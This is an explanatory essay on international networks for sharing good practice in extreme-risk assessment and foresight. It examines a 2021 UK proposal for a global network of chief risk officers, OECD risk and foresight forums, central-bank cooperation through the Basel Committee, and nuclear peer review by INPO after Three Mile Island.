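# International networks for sharing good practice in extreme-risk assessment and foresight

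## What the networks are for, and the proposal for a global one

International networks for extreme-risk assessment let governments and their expert advisers compare how they identify, rank and prepare for disasters that could reach the whole world. Some networks only hold a yearly meeting, while others inspect members' facilities, publish joint scientific reports or pass warnings between governments. Most deal with a single hazard, such as reactor accidents or epidemics, and each government ranks different hazards against one another largely on its own. In 2021 a group of British researchers proposed a network that would cover all extreme risks. Their proposal is short and leaves most of the design open.

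*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with a global reach. The term covers global catastrophic risks, for which many research papers use a rough threshold of a tenth of the human population lost, and existential risks, which could cause humanity's early extinction or permanently wreck its prospects. British official documents sometimes use the term more loosely. *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (Government Actuary's Department, 2022) notes that a House of Lords committee used it to mean high-impact events that would do widespread damage to society. A purely national disaster could meet that definition. The global sense matters for a network because a disaster confined to one country gives other governments less reason to pool their work.

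The likelihood of such events is a matter of judgement. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the report's lead authors, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. He attributes the largest part of that risk, about one in ten, to artificial intelligence that is not aligned with human aims, and puts all natural hazards together at about one in 10,000. In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to Parliament, Ord called these rough personal estimates and added that other experts would differ. The case for a network does not depend on the exact figure, because a risk many times smaller would still be large by the standards that governments apply to floods or rail accidents.

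Governments look for such dangers in several ways. In a national risk assessment, a government periodically ranks the threats it faces by likelihood and impact. Foresight is the structured study of possible futures to inform decisions now, without claiming to predict which will happen. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of new threats or changes. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) gives British examples of the last two. For horizon scanning, a committee of officials met every quarter to review emergencies that might arise over the next six months. For foresight, the government planned a project on how ageing, climate change and digital technology could alter known risks or create new ones.

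### How a national risk assessment ranks a threat, and why extreme risks drop out

The UK's assessment is classified, but the government publishes an external version, most recently the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the method. For each threat, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that it happens within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. They place that chance in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. They then score the harm from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Panels of outside experts challenge the results, and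 each of the 2026 edition's 95 scenarios appears as a point on a grid.

Suppose the assessors are comparing a pandemic that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people with an industrial disaster that has a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing 500. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected toll of 10,000 a year for the pandemic and 50 a year for the industrial disaster, so the pandemic kills 200 times as many people on average. A grid instead uses the chance that each event happens at least once within the planning period. If *p* is the yearly chance and *n* the number of years, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

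| Planning period | Pandemic (1 in 1,000 a year) | Industrial disaster (1 in 10 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2% | 19% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 41% |
| 15 years | 1.5% | 79% |
| 25 years | 2.5% | 93% |

Over two years, the pandemic is at the very top of the lowest likelihood band, and a minister who ignored it would have a 1 in 500 chance of facing it. Over five years it is one band higher, and over fifteen years it is two bands higher.

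The impact score does not compensate for this, because the scale stops at 5. A scenario with 10 million deaths scores no higher than any smaller disaster that reaches the top level. The scores also count mainly domestic harm, even for events abroad, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register. If those 10 million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, the UK's share would be under 100,000. Each government that counts this way enters only its own share, so no grid shows the total. Some extreme risks are never scored. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which follows a similar method, discounts "extreme or implausible variations" of a hazard before anyone estimates its likelihood.

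This weakness is real but narrower than critics sometimes imply. The 2026 register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%, so a familiar extreme risk can rank very high. The risks most likely to be left out are rare, slow or unprecedented. There is also a case for short horizons. The Cabinet Office argued in 2022 that uncertainty about malicious threats becomes unacceptable beyond two years. An expected-deaths figure is also only as reliable as the yearly probability used to calculate it, and nobody can measure that probability for an engineered pandemic.

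Covid-19 showed how much harm a wrong entry in a national risk assessment can do. In a January debate in the House of Lords (2023), the peer who opened it recalled a senior official's assurance that other governments regarded the UK's assessment as a "gold standard". The assessors had put a pandemic in the top tier of risks, but they had influenza in mind. They expected a coronavirus to cause up to 100 deaths, but Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people by the time of the debate. Ord and his co-authors point out that the estimate was out of line with academic evidence and other risk reports at the time, and that the influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Other governments' good opinion of the British method did not expose the error, which suggests that a network whose members only praised one another's assessments would not have helped.

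Ord told the Lords inquiry that countries which had lived through SARS, an earlier coronavirus, in the early 2000s were better prepared for Covid-19. The UK tends to learn only from its own disasters. Ord (2021) observes in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* that it added volcanic ash to its risk assessment in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s had pointed to the danger. The simplest argument for a network is that a government could learn the same lesson earlier, and with less harm, from another country's disaster.

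That argument assumes that governments are held back by a lack of knowledge. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, identified other problems through interviews and a roundtable with officials and outside experts. Departments struggled to give risks priority over daily pressures, coordination from the centre was weak, and outsiders seldom examined preparedness until a crisis had begun. If that is right, better information from abroad would go to departments that still struggle to make time for it.

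### The 2021 proposal

*Future Proof* does propose a remedy for officials' heavy workloads, and its idea for a network follows from that remedy. It recommends that the UK appoint a chief risk officer, a single official accountable for how all of the government's risks are managed. The post is part of a structure common in finance, the "three lines of defence". Departments manage their own risks day to day, the chief risk officer assigns responsibility for each risk to a minister and checks the plans, and an independent institute audits the whole system. Ord estimated that this would cost £8.26 million a year, about half for staff and half for a fund to carry out the first changes.

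Once the post exists, the UK could urge other countries to create their own and encourage the holders to meet every year. The report gives this proposal a single paragraph. At the meetings, countries would share information, learn from each other's risk assessments and study why some had been better prepared for Covid-19 than others. They would also make sure that every national risk assessment and foresight programme drew on expertise from around the world. The report's suggested model is the Bank for International Settlements, through which central banks coordinate. The next proposal in the list, a treaty on risks to the future of humanity, would go much further.

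The paragraph proposing the global network leaves open who may join, who pays, whether there would be permanent staff, and how officials could compare assessments that are secret at home. It is also unclear whether members would be officials or independent experts. The report proposes a network of chief risk officers, but *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a shorter Centre for Long-Term Resilience article by Ord and Sophie Dannreuther, describes a global network of experts. Independent experts would be freer than officials to criticise a government in public but less able to change its plans.

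Organisations outside government already have something similar. The World Economic Forum runs a community of chief risk officers, and its published account of one meeting, *From a risky to a resilient future* (2025), reports as the main lesson that organisations need to adapt and innovate in the face of the unknown. Members may well say more useful things in private, but the published account is thin, and it shows how little a meeting can produce when nobody has to bring a risk assessment.

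### What the UK government did with it

Two parliamentary committees supported the domestic half of the proposal, but senior officials resisted it. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a December 2021 report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, called for a Government Chief Risk Officer to head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. A committee of MPs pressed for a similar post. *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, in Civil Service World, reported that Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, thought the role could blur lines of accountability and tempt the heads of departments to shift responsibility to others. Another senior official, Chris Wormald, doubted that any one person could do the job.

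In its formal reply in March 2022, the government promised "further consideration" of a chief risk officer and repeated the worry about accountability. Ministers were more receptive to international work. They accepted a recommendation to set out how the UK would engage in international forums, and backed a World Health Organization plan for a network to track pathogens. The reply does not mention a network of risk officers, but it lists the countries that respondents to a public consultation most often named as models of resilience (the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Japan), so there was some interest in learning from abroad even without a body to organise it.

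That year, Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge repeated the call for annual meetings in a joint statement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They said explicitly that the UK should reform itself first and then lead others. In December the government published its Resilience Framework, which created a Head of Resilience and lengthened the assessment's horizon from two years to five for some risks. In its *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that the framework left out the chief risk officer. The Centre wanted a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, and was still asking the UK to promote a multilateral forum on extreme risks.

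Ministers never argued against the network in these exchanges. It stalled along with the post that the proposal had made it depend on. That dependence looks like a flaw in the plan, since a yearly meeting costs little and does not require attendees to hold the same title. The Head of Resilience could have invited counterparts from other governments without settling the dispute over accountability in Whitehall.

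### Three ways to run a network

Whoever convenes such a body has to decide how it will govern itself. The standard account is *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), by the public management scholars Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis. They consider groups of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own, and they call a network effective if it achieves something its members could not have achieved separately. The members can run the network jointly, one of them can lead it, or they can set up a separate body solely to run it, here called a secretariat, which may be as small as one person. Provan and Kenis propose that the best arrangement depends on four conditions.

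| Who runs the network | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for skills held in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The members jointly | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| A lead member | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| A separate secretariat | Moderately widespread | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

The reasoning is mostly about the effort of coordination. Running a network jointly suits a group whose members can all meet and talk, and Provan and Kenis suggest that it works best with fewer than six to eight. The number of pairs of members rises from 28 in a network of eight to 780 in a network of forty. As numbers grow, people either neglect the network's problems or spend their time arranging meetings, and distance makes this worse. A leader or secretariat spares members from dealing with everyone else directly.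 A network that has to check quality, raise money or settle disputes may also need one, because a group of equals with full-time jobs elsewhere may contain nobody who is good at those things.

When members run a network jointly, enthusiasm fades and a few of them end up doing most of the work. A single lead member is efficient but tends to shape the network around its own needs, and the others lose interest. A secretariat balances efficiency and participation, though members may come to see it as a bureaucracy.

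By these criteria, the *Future Proof* paragraph combines features of three different arrangements. Its heading has the UK "creating and then leading" the network, which implies a lead member. Its yearly meeting of officials is a gathering of equals. Its model, the Bank for International Settlements, is a standing institution. A worldwide membership would be far too large to run the network jointly. A founding group of the UK, Australia, Japan and New Zealand, the countries envisaged as early partners for the proposed treaty, would be small enough. Provan and Kenis think that a jointly run network can later move to either of the other arrangements, while one that has adopted a leader or a secretariat has fewer ways to change.

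Provan and Kenis offered this theory as a set of propositions for others to test. Their examples include hospitals, wood-processing firms and film studios, which do not have to keep state secrets from one another as governments do. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a review of some fifteen years of later empirical studies, concludes that the theory still needs development and testing before it can guide practice. For now, the theory is safest used as a list of questions to ask about a network, with the threshold of six to eight members as a rule of thumb.

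### Five views of what to build

People who want governments to learn from one another about extreme risks disagree over what kind of body would help, and each proposal rests on a different view of what goes wrong now. Advocates of regular meetings think officials lack each other's experience and will speak frankly only among colleagues who do the same job. Advocates of peer inspection, who cite nuclear power as an example, doubt that any organisation sees its own weaknesses and want experts from other members to look for them. Advocates of a standing scientific panel, like the one on climate, think governments lack an agreed reading of the evidence that no single government can dismiss as another's opinion. Advocates of a shared warning and response network, who cite health and asteroid defence, care most about the hours and days after a threat appears. Others think governments often know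 enough already but still fail to act, and that only legal duties will make them do so.

Some of these designs could coexist, but money and political attention are limited, and the underlying disagreements are as much about facts as about preferences. One is whether ignorance or neglect does more to leave countries unprepared. Another is whether anyone can tell how well prepared a country is before a disaster, which matters because a network that spreads the wrong practice harms all its members. It is also uncertain whether governments will share their secret assessments with each other, whether rivals can belong to the same body, and whether that body would survive if its most powerful member left.

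## The case for regular meetings of government risk officials

Regular meetings would make risk officials less isolated. Few people in any government compile its national risk assessment, and nobody else in the country does quite the same job. South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in 2015, so a South Korean official at such a meeting might well have challenged Britain's low estimate of coronavirus deaths. Officials are also more likely to admit doubts to a foreign colleague with the same problem than to a parliamentary committee that could publish them.

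Risk officials would mostly exchange methods, which are easy to copy. A scoring scale or a scenario template contains few secrets, and a government that borrows one saves years of trial and error. The UK and the Netherlands pioneered public national risk assessments in 2007 and 2008, according to *National Risk Assessments*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and many other governments have since produced their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, also argues that governments can plan improvements better if they measure their progress against other countries'.

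A few willing governments can start meeting without a treaty, and they can change the agenda as soon as a new threat appears. Supporters expect officials to build trust by working together, and think that firmer commitments, if governments want them, will then be easier to reach. The *Future Proof* proposal for yearly meetings of chief risk officers rests on the same expectation. It could have cited two networks that the OECD already ran, one for officials who manage risks and one for officials who study the future.

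### The OECD's risk forum

The High Level Risk Forum has met since 2011 under the OECD's Public Governance Committee. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014), it brings together government officials, corporate risk managers, think tanks and civil society to exchange practices. This mixture provides a wide range of experience, but the argument that officials will speak frankly assumes they are meeting privately as equals. Marsh McLennan, which sells insurance broking and risk advice, is described in its *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risk* as a strategic partner of the forum and a participant throughout the forum's first progress review. Officials might speak more carefully in front of a firm that sells risk advice.

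The forum developed the 2014 Recommendation, which remains its main product. All 38 OECD members have adhered to it, as have Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia. It has five principles:

- Governments should have a national strategy that covers all hazards and looks beyond their borders.
- They should prepare by means of foresight, risk assessments and plans for paying for disasters.
- They should make the public and businesses aware of the risks and encourage investment in prevention.
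- They should be able to adapt in a crisis, which includes training and sharing information with other countries.
- They should be open about their decisions, accept accountability for them and learn from experience.

The Recommendation defines critical risks by their likelihood and "the national significance of their disruptive consequences", a definition that covers earthquakes, pandemics and organised crime. As with national registers, all 41 governments could therefore follow the Recommendation in full without anyone adding up the global harm.

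As a compromise on secrecy, the Recommendation advises governments to share their processes and methods even when they have to withhold intelligence. Two countries could then compare how they estimate the likelihood of an engineered pandemic without revealing the estimates. The drawback is that errors are often in the numbers themselves. A foreign expert could have caught Britain's coronavirus error only by seeing the figure.

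The forum follows up through questionnaires in which governments describe their own arrangements. OECD staff compile the answers, and the Public Governance Committee reports to the Council, the OECD's governing body. The Council asked for the first report within three years. The forum surveyed 34 countries in 2016, and the Council received the report in 2018. The second report draws on surveys that the OECD ran between 2022 and 2025. With two rounds in about a decade, a government that neglects a provision can go years without being asked about it again.

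In January and February 2026, the OECD (2026) invited public comments on a revision of its 2014 Recommendation. The draft responds to Covid-19, fragile supply chains, extreme weather and hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war. It calls for officials to be held accountable when they fail to carry out their responsibilities, which the 2014 text does not do explicitly. Like the roughly 180 OECD Recommendations in force, it would express a political commitment but create no binding duty. The final draft had to go to the Public Governance Committee and then to the Council, and public documents do not make clear whether the Council has adopted it. The new Recommendation that ministers welcomed at their June meeting concerned quantum technologies (OECD, 2026).

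### Seven steps for an unfamiliar risk

A national risk assessment works best for hazards with a track record. For newer ones, the OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* offers a seven-step procedure. A government first sets up ways to detect risks early, then assesses them and shares the results across departments. Next it examines how well it could manage each risk and where the gaps are, and makes prioritized recommendations. It runs exercises to test whether the gaps are real and the proposed remedies would work. It then writes plans that can change as the threat does. Last, it builds the recommendations into its policies and budget, and monitors what happens.

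A companion working paper, *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, proposes tools for the early steps. Analysts scan patents, crowd forecasts and the output of generative AI for weak signs of change. They can then draw a futures wheel, a diagram that traces an event's consequences and what those would lead to in turn. In a cross-impact analysis, they ask how each development would change the chance of the others. They also consider how the risk might behave in several imagined futures. These tools are meant to widen the range of dangers that officials consider, and none of them yields the kind of probability needed to place a risk on a risk grid.

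The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* rates four governments from "nascent" to "pioneering" on each step. OECD staff based the ratings on documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials.

| Country | What works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | One agency combines the ministries' threat assessments into a document that binds them all once the cabinet approves it | Money and action plans that match the recommendations |
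| Ireland | Horizon scanning and public consultation feed two separate national risk assessments | Regular exercises for emerging risks, and systematic planning |
| South Korea | A dedicated centre looks for new hazards and reports twice a year | Clear priorities among recommendations, and exercises tied closely to foresight |
| United States | Federal, state, local and private bodies share the work | A single office in the Department of Homeland Security with charge of comprehensive risk assessment |

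Advocates of a network want officials to make this kind of comparison. An Irish official can see that South Korea already runs exercises that include new hazards, and can ask how it does so. All four governments are better at finding risks than at planning and budgeting for them, so the most useful lesson may be about planning and budgeting. Governments usually start learning after something has gone wrong. South Korea reorganised its system after the Itaewon crowd crush killed more than 150 people in Seoul in 2022, and Britain acted on volcanic ash only after an eruption.

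### The foresight officials' network

The OECD has run the Government Foresight Community since 2014. It now has more than 1,100 members from over 50 countries, all foresight specialists in governments or international organisations. Every October, invited members meet for two days at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, spending one day on methods and one on applying them to particular subjects. Anyone may join an online meeting in April, and experts teach online classes during the year. OECD staff organise the community, so it has what Provan and Kenis call a secretariat.

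The OECD (2021) held the October 2021 annual meeting online under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Nearly 200 people attended. Members led 31 discussion groups in two rounds, with about a dozen people in each group if attendance was even. One group discussed why foresight products fail, and another discussed what a good horizon-scanning service would look like. In a separate session, officials brought problems from their own work and said whether they had found an approach or were still struggling, so newcomers could learn from people who had already set up a foresight unit.

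The keynote session that year was about existential risk, and Toby Ord was on the panel. It took place a few months after *Future Proof* had called for a new global network. Officials from around the world were therefore already discussing extreme risks together, though at a conference and without national risk assessments to review. The published summary concludes only that there "may be a role" for the community in shaping what governments do about such risks. The Chatham House Rule shields speakers from press attention, but it does little to protect a secret shared with a dozen people they barely know. The community seems well suited to spreading methods but not to finding mistakes in a particular country's estimates.

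### Why central bankers find it easier

*Future Proof* took its model from finance. The Bank for International Settlements, in Basel, Switzerland, belongs to 63 central banks, whose governors meet there privately every two months to discuss the world economy and financial markets. The bank's staff also collect figures on cross-border lending, which no central bank could compile alone. The bank has its own earnings, so the meetings do not depend on a yearly grant from governments.

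The Bank for International Settlements also hosts the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of leading economies, set up the committee at the end of 1974, months after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid in the middle of currency trades. The committee has no legal power. Its members agree on each standard by consensus, usually after publishing a draft for comment, and each member then has to get it written into domestic law or regulation.

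The committee's 1988 standard concerned capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If *Aᵢ* is the value of each asset and *wᵢ* a weight for its riskiness, the rule was:

capital ≥ 8% × Σ *wᵢAᵢ*

A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 of capital to make it. A $100 mortgage had a weight of 50% and needed $4. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule, most of them without a seat on the committee.

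Countries with international banks had reasons beyond goodwill to adopt the standard, even though it was voluntary in law. The United States and Britain had agreed on a capital standard between themselves in 1987, and other countries could reasonably fear that their banks would lose access to New York and London if they stayed outside. Investors and foreign regulators were also wary of banks that fell short.

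The financial crisis of 2008 showed that such a network can spread mistakes as efficiently as good ideas. From 2002, American regulators gave mortgage-backed securities with the highest credit rating a weight of only 20%, and the committee took the same approach in its revised standard of 2004. An American bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of top-rated securities built from them. When house prices fell, many of those securities proved far riskier than their ratings implied. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, reported core capital of about 11% of its weighted assets, well above the 4% minimum, only days before it went bankrupt in September 2008.

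Ignorance was part of the problem, but central bankers had also heard warnings and mostly did not act on them. William White and Claudio Borio, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, had warned for years that rapid growth in credit and asset prices could end in a crisis. Once the crisis came, central banks cooperated quickly. Six of them cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008, and by December the US Federal Reserve had lent more than $500 billion to its foreign counterparts so that banks abroad would not run out of dollars. Years of meetings probably helped, although each central bank also had its own urgent reasons to act.

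The committee agreed on stricter standards in 2010. In 2012 its members began checking whether each other's national rules met those standards, which suggests that they no longer thought promises were enough. In 2014 the reviewers judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept its main exceptions.

Risk officials lack much of what made even this imperfect record possible. Central bank governors hold similar posts with similar powers, whereas risk officials' roles vary more between countries. Ireland, for example, divides its national risk assessments between two departments. A governor persuaded at a meeting can lend money or press for a change in interest rates, but a risk official still has to persuade ministers and a finance ministry. Bankers can compare capital ratios from audited accounts, but nobody has an equivalent figure for readiness against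 an engineered pandemic. Banks also fail often enough for supervisors to learn from them, while an official could spend a career on extreme risks without seeing one occur.

The most important difference is probably that investors and foreign regulators can punish a country whose banks are weak, whereas investors don't withdraw money because a government has failed to prepare for a pandemic that may not come for decades. Governments can create such pressure deliberately, as they have with reviews of controls on financial crime, but that requires much more than meetings.

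### Visits by peers, and a network outside government

European Union members help each other in disasters through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, which also lets a government invite experts from other countries to review how it manages disaster risk. The experts study documents, interview officials and write recommendations, which the host is free to reject. Interviews let them ask follow-up questions, which a questionnaire does not allow. But the reviews are voluntary, so governments with the most to hide may never request one.

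The Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA) is a network of experts from many disciplines and has no official standing. Its *Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024) defines systemic risk as the potential for multiple, interconnected and increasingly severe impacts on human and natural systems. It traces today's overlapping crises to shared causes, chiefly the rapid growth of industry and consumption since the Second World War. ASRA's members want leaders to have an explicit mandate to deal with systemic risk, and funders to spend radically more on it. They also want investment to be redirected and the public to participate more widely in decisions.

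Serving officials could hardly sign such a report, since much of it criticises policies that their ministers defend. The freedom to make such criticisms is the main advantage of staying outside government, but outside experts see only the assessments that governments publish, and no department has to respond to them. The report addresses governments, investors, philanthropists and communities, so it would be hard to trace any decision back to it.

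### What the OECD found in its own members

The OECD's second progress report, *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, finds that governments have carried out most of the Recommendation's provisions, though results are uneven within each of the five principles.

| Principle | What has spread | What lags behind |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | More countries have one, and most have updated theirs since 2016 | Most have not defined the core capabilities they would need in a major disaster |
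| Anticipation | Many more countries have a national risk assessment | Results seldom guide investment, and the commonest tools focus on the best-known risks |
| Awareness and prevention | Almost all have tools to inform the public about extreme weather, and many now publish risk registers | Fewer than half tell infrastructure operators about the risk of malicious attacks |
| Crisis management | Emergency plans make more use of scientific advice | International cooperation is among the least developed and least exercised parts |
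| Accountability and learning | Governments tell the public about natural hazards | Most have no standing process for learning from past crises |

The best evidence for the forum is the spread of public risk registers, which were rare in 2016 and are now common. But governments can know about a risk without paying for stockpiles or spare capacity, as happened with Covid-19. The OECD saw the same problem in the fuel shortages that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A risk assessment can still influence strategy without changing spending much. PRIO points out that Britain has based its national security strategy on one since 2010.

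The finding on international cooperation is mostly about joint action in a crisis, such as common exercises, rather than exchanging methods in quieter times, so it is less awkward for an international forum than it first appears. A network could be good at exchanging methods without improving joint action. The finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that regular meetings will lead to practical cooperation, since the forum had been meeting for more than a decade.

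It is difficult to say how much the forum contributed to the progress. Nearly all the governments surveyed told the OECD that the Recommendation had inspired their national strategies in some respect, but they were answering the organisation whose text they had endorsed, so some politeness is likely. Citations in national documents are better evidence. Germany cites the Recommendation in its resilience strategy, and Ireland cites OECD guidance several times in its instructions on critical infrastructure. Even so, a government may cite an international standard to support a decision it had already made.

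Other causes could explain the spread of risk assessments. The British and Dutch versions are older than the forum. An EU law from December 2013, five months before the Recommendation, obliges member states to assess their disaster risks and to review the assessments at least every three years. Ireland's Department of Defence produces its assessment under that law. An EU rule also makes regional funds conditional on a national risk assessment. The OECD lists this rule among the uses of its Recommendation, but a government that complies to get the money is responding to an incentive the forum does not control.

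The practices that declined are more revealing. The first report had asked governments to pay more attention to emerging risks and to the links between different risks, but fewer governments supported research on either in the second survey. Fewer also reviewed their policies after disasters, although disasters had become more frequent. These changes are small, and each survey covered only 34 countries, not necessarily the same ones, so a single changed answer moves the result by about three percentage points. The declines are still some evidence against the idea that governments will act on a request merely because their officials meet regularly.

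The first report also gives reason to doubt how well the forum could judge its members. It concluded that, with a few exceptions, they could contain the local impact of disasters without long disruption to social order or damage to the wider economy. Covid-19 arrived within about two years of the report reaching the Council, and by the OECD's count it had killed more than 3.26 million people in OECD countries by early 2023. The judgement may have been fair for floods and storms, which made up most of the members' recent experience, but it was badly wrong for the kind of disaster a network on extreme risks would exist to address.

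To isolate the forum's effect, researchers would need to compare its members with similar countries outside it and check whether budgets changed after officials learned of a practice abroad. The OECD's surveys cannot support that comparison because they cover only governments that have adhered to the Recommendation and rely on those governments' own reports.

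## The case for inspection by peers, as in nuclear power

Officials who fill in a questionnaire can report only the weaknesses they know about and are willing to admit. Advocates of peer inspection think this is why discussion alone changes so little. People stop noticing a fault they walk past every day, and junior staff learn not to bring it up. An expert who runs a similar plant elsewhere will often spot it at once and will know which excuses to believe. A manager can forget general advice from a conference, but will find it harder to ignore a specific defect that respected colleagues have seen.

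Most of the evidence for peer inspection comes from nuclear power, where operators have been inspecting one another's plants since 1980. They call this peer review, which here means an examination of one member's plants or institutions by experts from other members, not the vetting of scientific papers.

### What American operators set up after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and partly melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the companies that owned other reactors saw that one badly run plant could put them all out of business. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Before the end of the year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO),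 a non-profit body in Atlanta, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it.

INPO serves its members as a large secretariat, and inspection on its scale costs far more than a yearly meeting. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives its budget that year as $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues, to cover about 100 reactors. It had some 300 permanent staff and 60 people on loan from the industry, about as many as it has today. In 2006, operators also lent it more than 600 people for short assignments.

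A team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant about every two years. They judge it against standards that INPO writes with the industry's help and often sets above the legal minimum. They look at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and they watch control-room staff deal with a simulated emergency. They also judge the safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety ahead of everything else. The final report lists strengths and "areas for improvement". In it, the company commits to specific action on each area for improvement, and later teams check whether the action worked.

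INPO follows each plant's data between visits. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, describes four levels of attention a station can receive. Just under 70% of stations are at the lowest level, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

At the end of each evaluation, the chief executive privately receives a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). By 2007 no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. Once a year the chief executives meet in a closed session, and INPO shows them everyone's rating by name. One of them called this "management by embarrassment" in describing it to Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO. By that executive's account, those with a 1 get praise and a plaque, those with a 3 sit quietly, and those with a 4 or 5 have to listen to a frank discussion of their problems.

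INPO arrived at this arrangement by trial and error. At first it sent its written reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording guarded, because the chief executives to whom INPO answered were nervous about the risks of blunt reports. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said that this led to more candid discussions. Competitors now see a company's rating but not the reasons for it, so a poor rating still embarrasses the company, and the reports can be frank enough to be useful. However, other operators cannot study a poor performer's report, although INPO sends them separate accounts of accidents and near misses.

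Embarrassment is not always enough. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's evaluators found managers who would not enforce standards and a head office that did little to help. A year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the chief executive, but the next evaluation was little better. The company's board pushed the senior managers into early retirement only after an industry panel had harshly criticised them. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant improved. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI companies, cites the same part of Rees's history and adds that INPO leaked damaging information to the regulator to get the managers removed.

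The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency with about 4,000 staff, can order a plant to shut. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot, but it persuaded several companies to close plants or delay opening them during its first 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure the regulator is told. The regulator also relies on an INPO-run board to accredit training programmes, and at least three of the five members who decide each case must come from outside the utilities.

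Plant owners also face financial pressure to meet INPO's standards. They buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that sells only to INPO members. Its staff read the evaluation reports at INPO's office, and a poor rating can raise the premium. INPO could suspend a member that refused to cooperate, which would make insurance hard to obtain, though by 2007 it had never needed to. Like the bankers' capital standard, INPO's standards are legally voluntary but expensive to ignore. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also reports the argument that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears stricter regulation if it stops.

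### Whether it made American plants safer

According to INPO, a typical American plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

Taylor and Wolak think INPO was a major cause of the improvement, but they also describe several others. Companies merged, and by 2012 ten of them owned more than 70% of the country's nuclear capacity and could run many plants the same way. Some states began to reward high output. In 1988, for example, California fixed the price of power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation made money. Elsewhere, owners started selling into open electricity markets, with similar effects.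 Average output was also already rising years before INPO existed, from below 50% of capacity in the early 1970s.

The most relevant statistical study is *Learning by Accident?* (1996), in which David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell examined how long American reactors ran between unplanned outages. They estimated the hazard, which is the chance that a reactor will fail in the next moment given that it has run without failing until now. They used a proportional hazards model, which in its general form is:

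*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline that depends on how long the reactor has been running. If *x* is 1 for periods after the accident and 0 before it, a *β* of −0.7 would mean the hazard had halved. The researchers found that the hazard fell significantly after Three Mile Island. It fell most at the plants that had been riskiest, and each plant improved with experience faster than it had before.

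INPO could have produced this pattern by embarrassing the worst performers, but stricter regulation could also have produced it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stepped up its own inspections in the same years, pressed for redesigned control rooms and more training, and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years. Some of the worst plants may also have had a run of bad luck before 1979 and would have improved anyway. Every American operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no group of similar plants outside it for comparison. The study shows that the industry improved after the accident, but not how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

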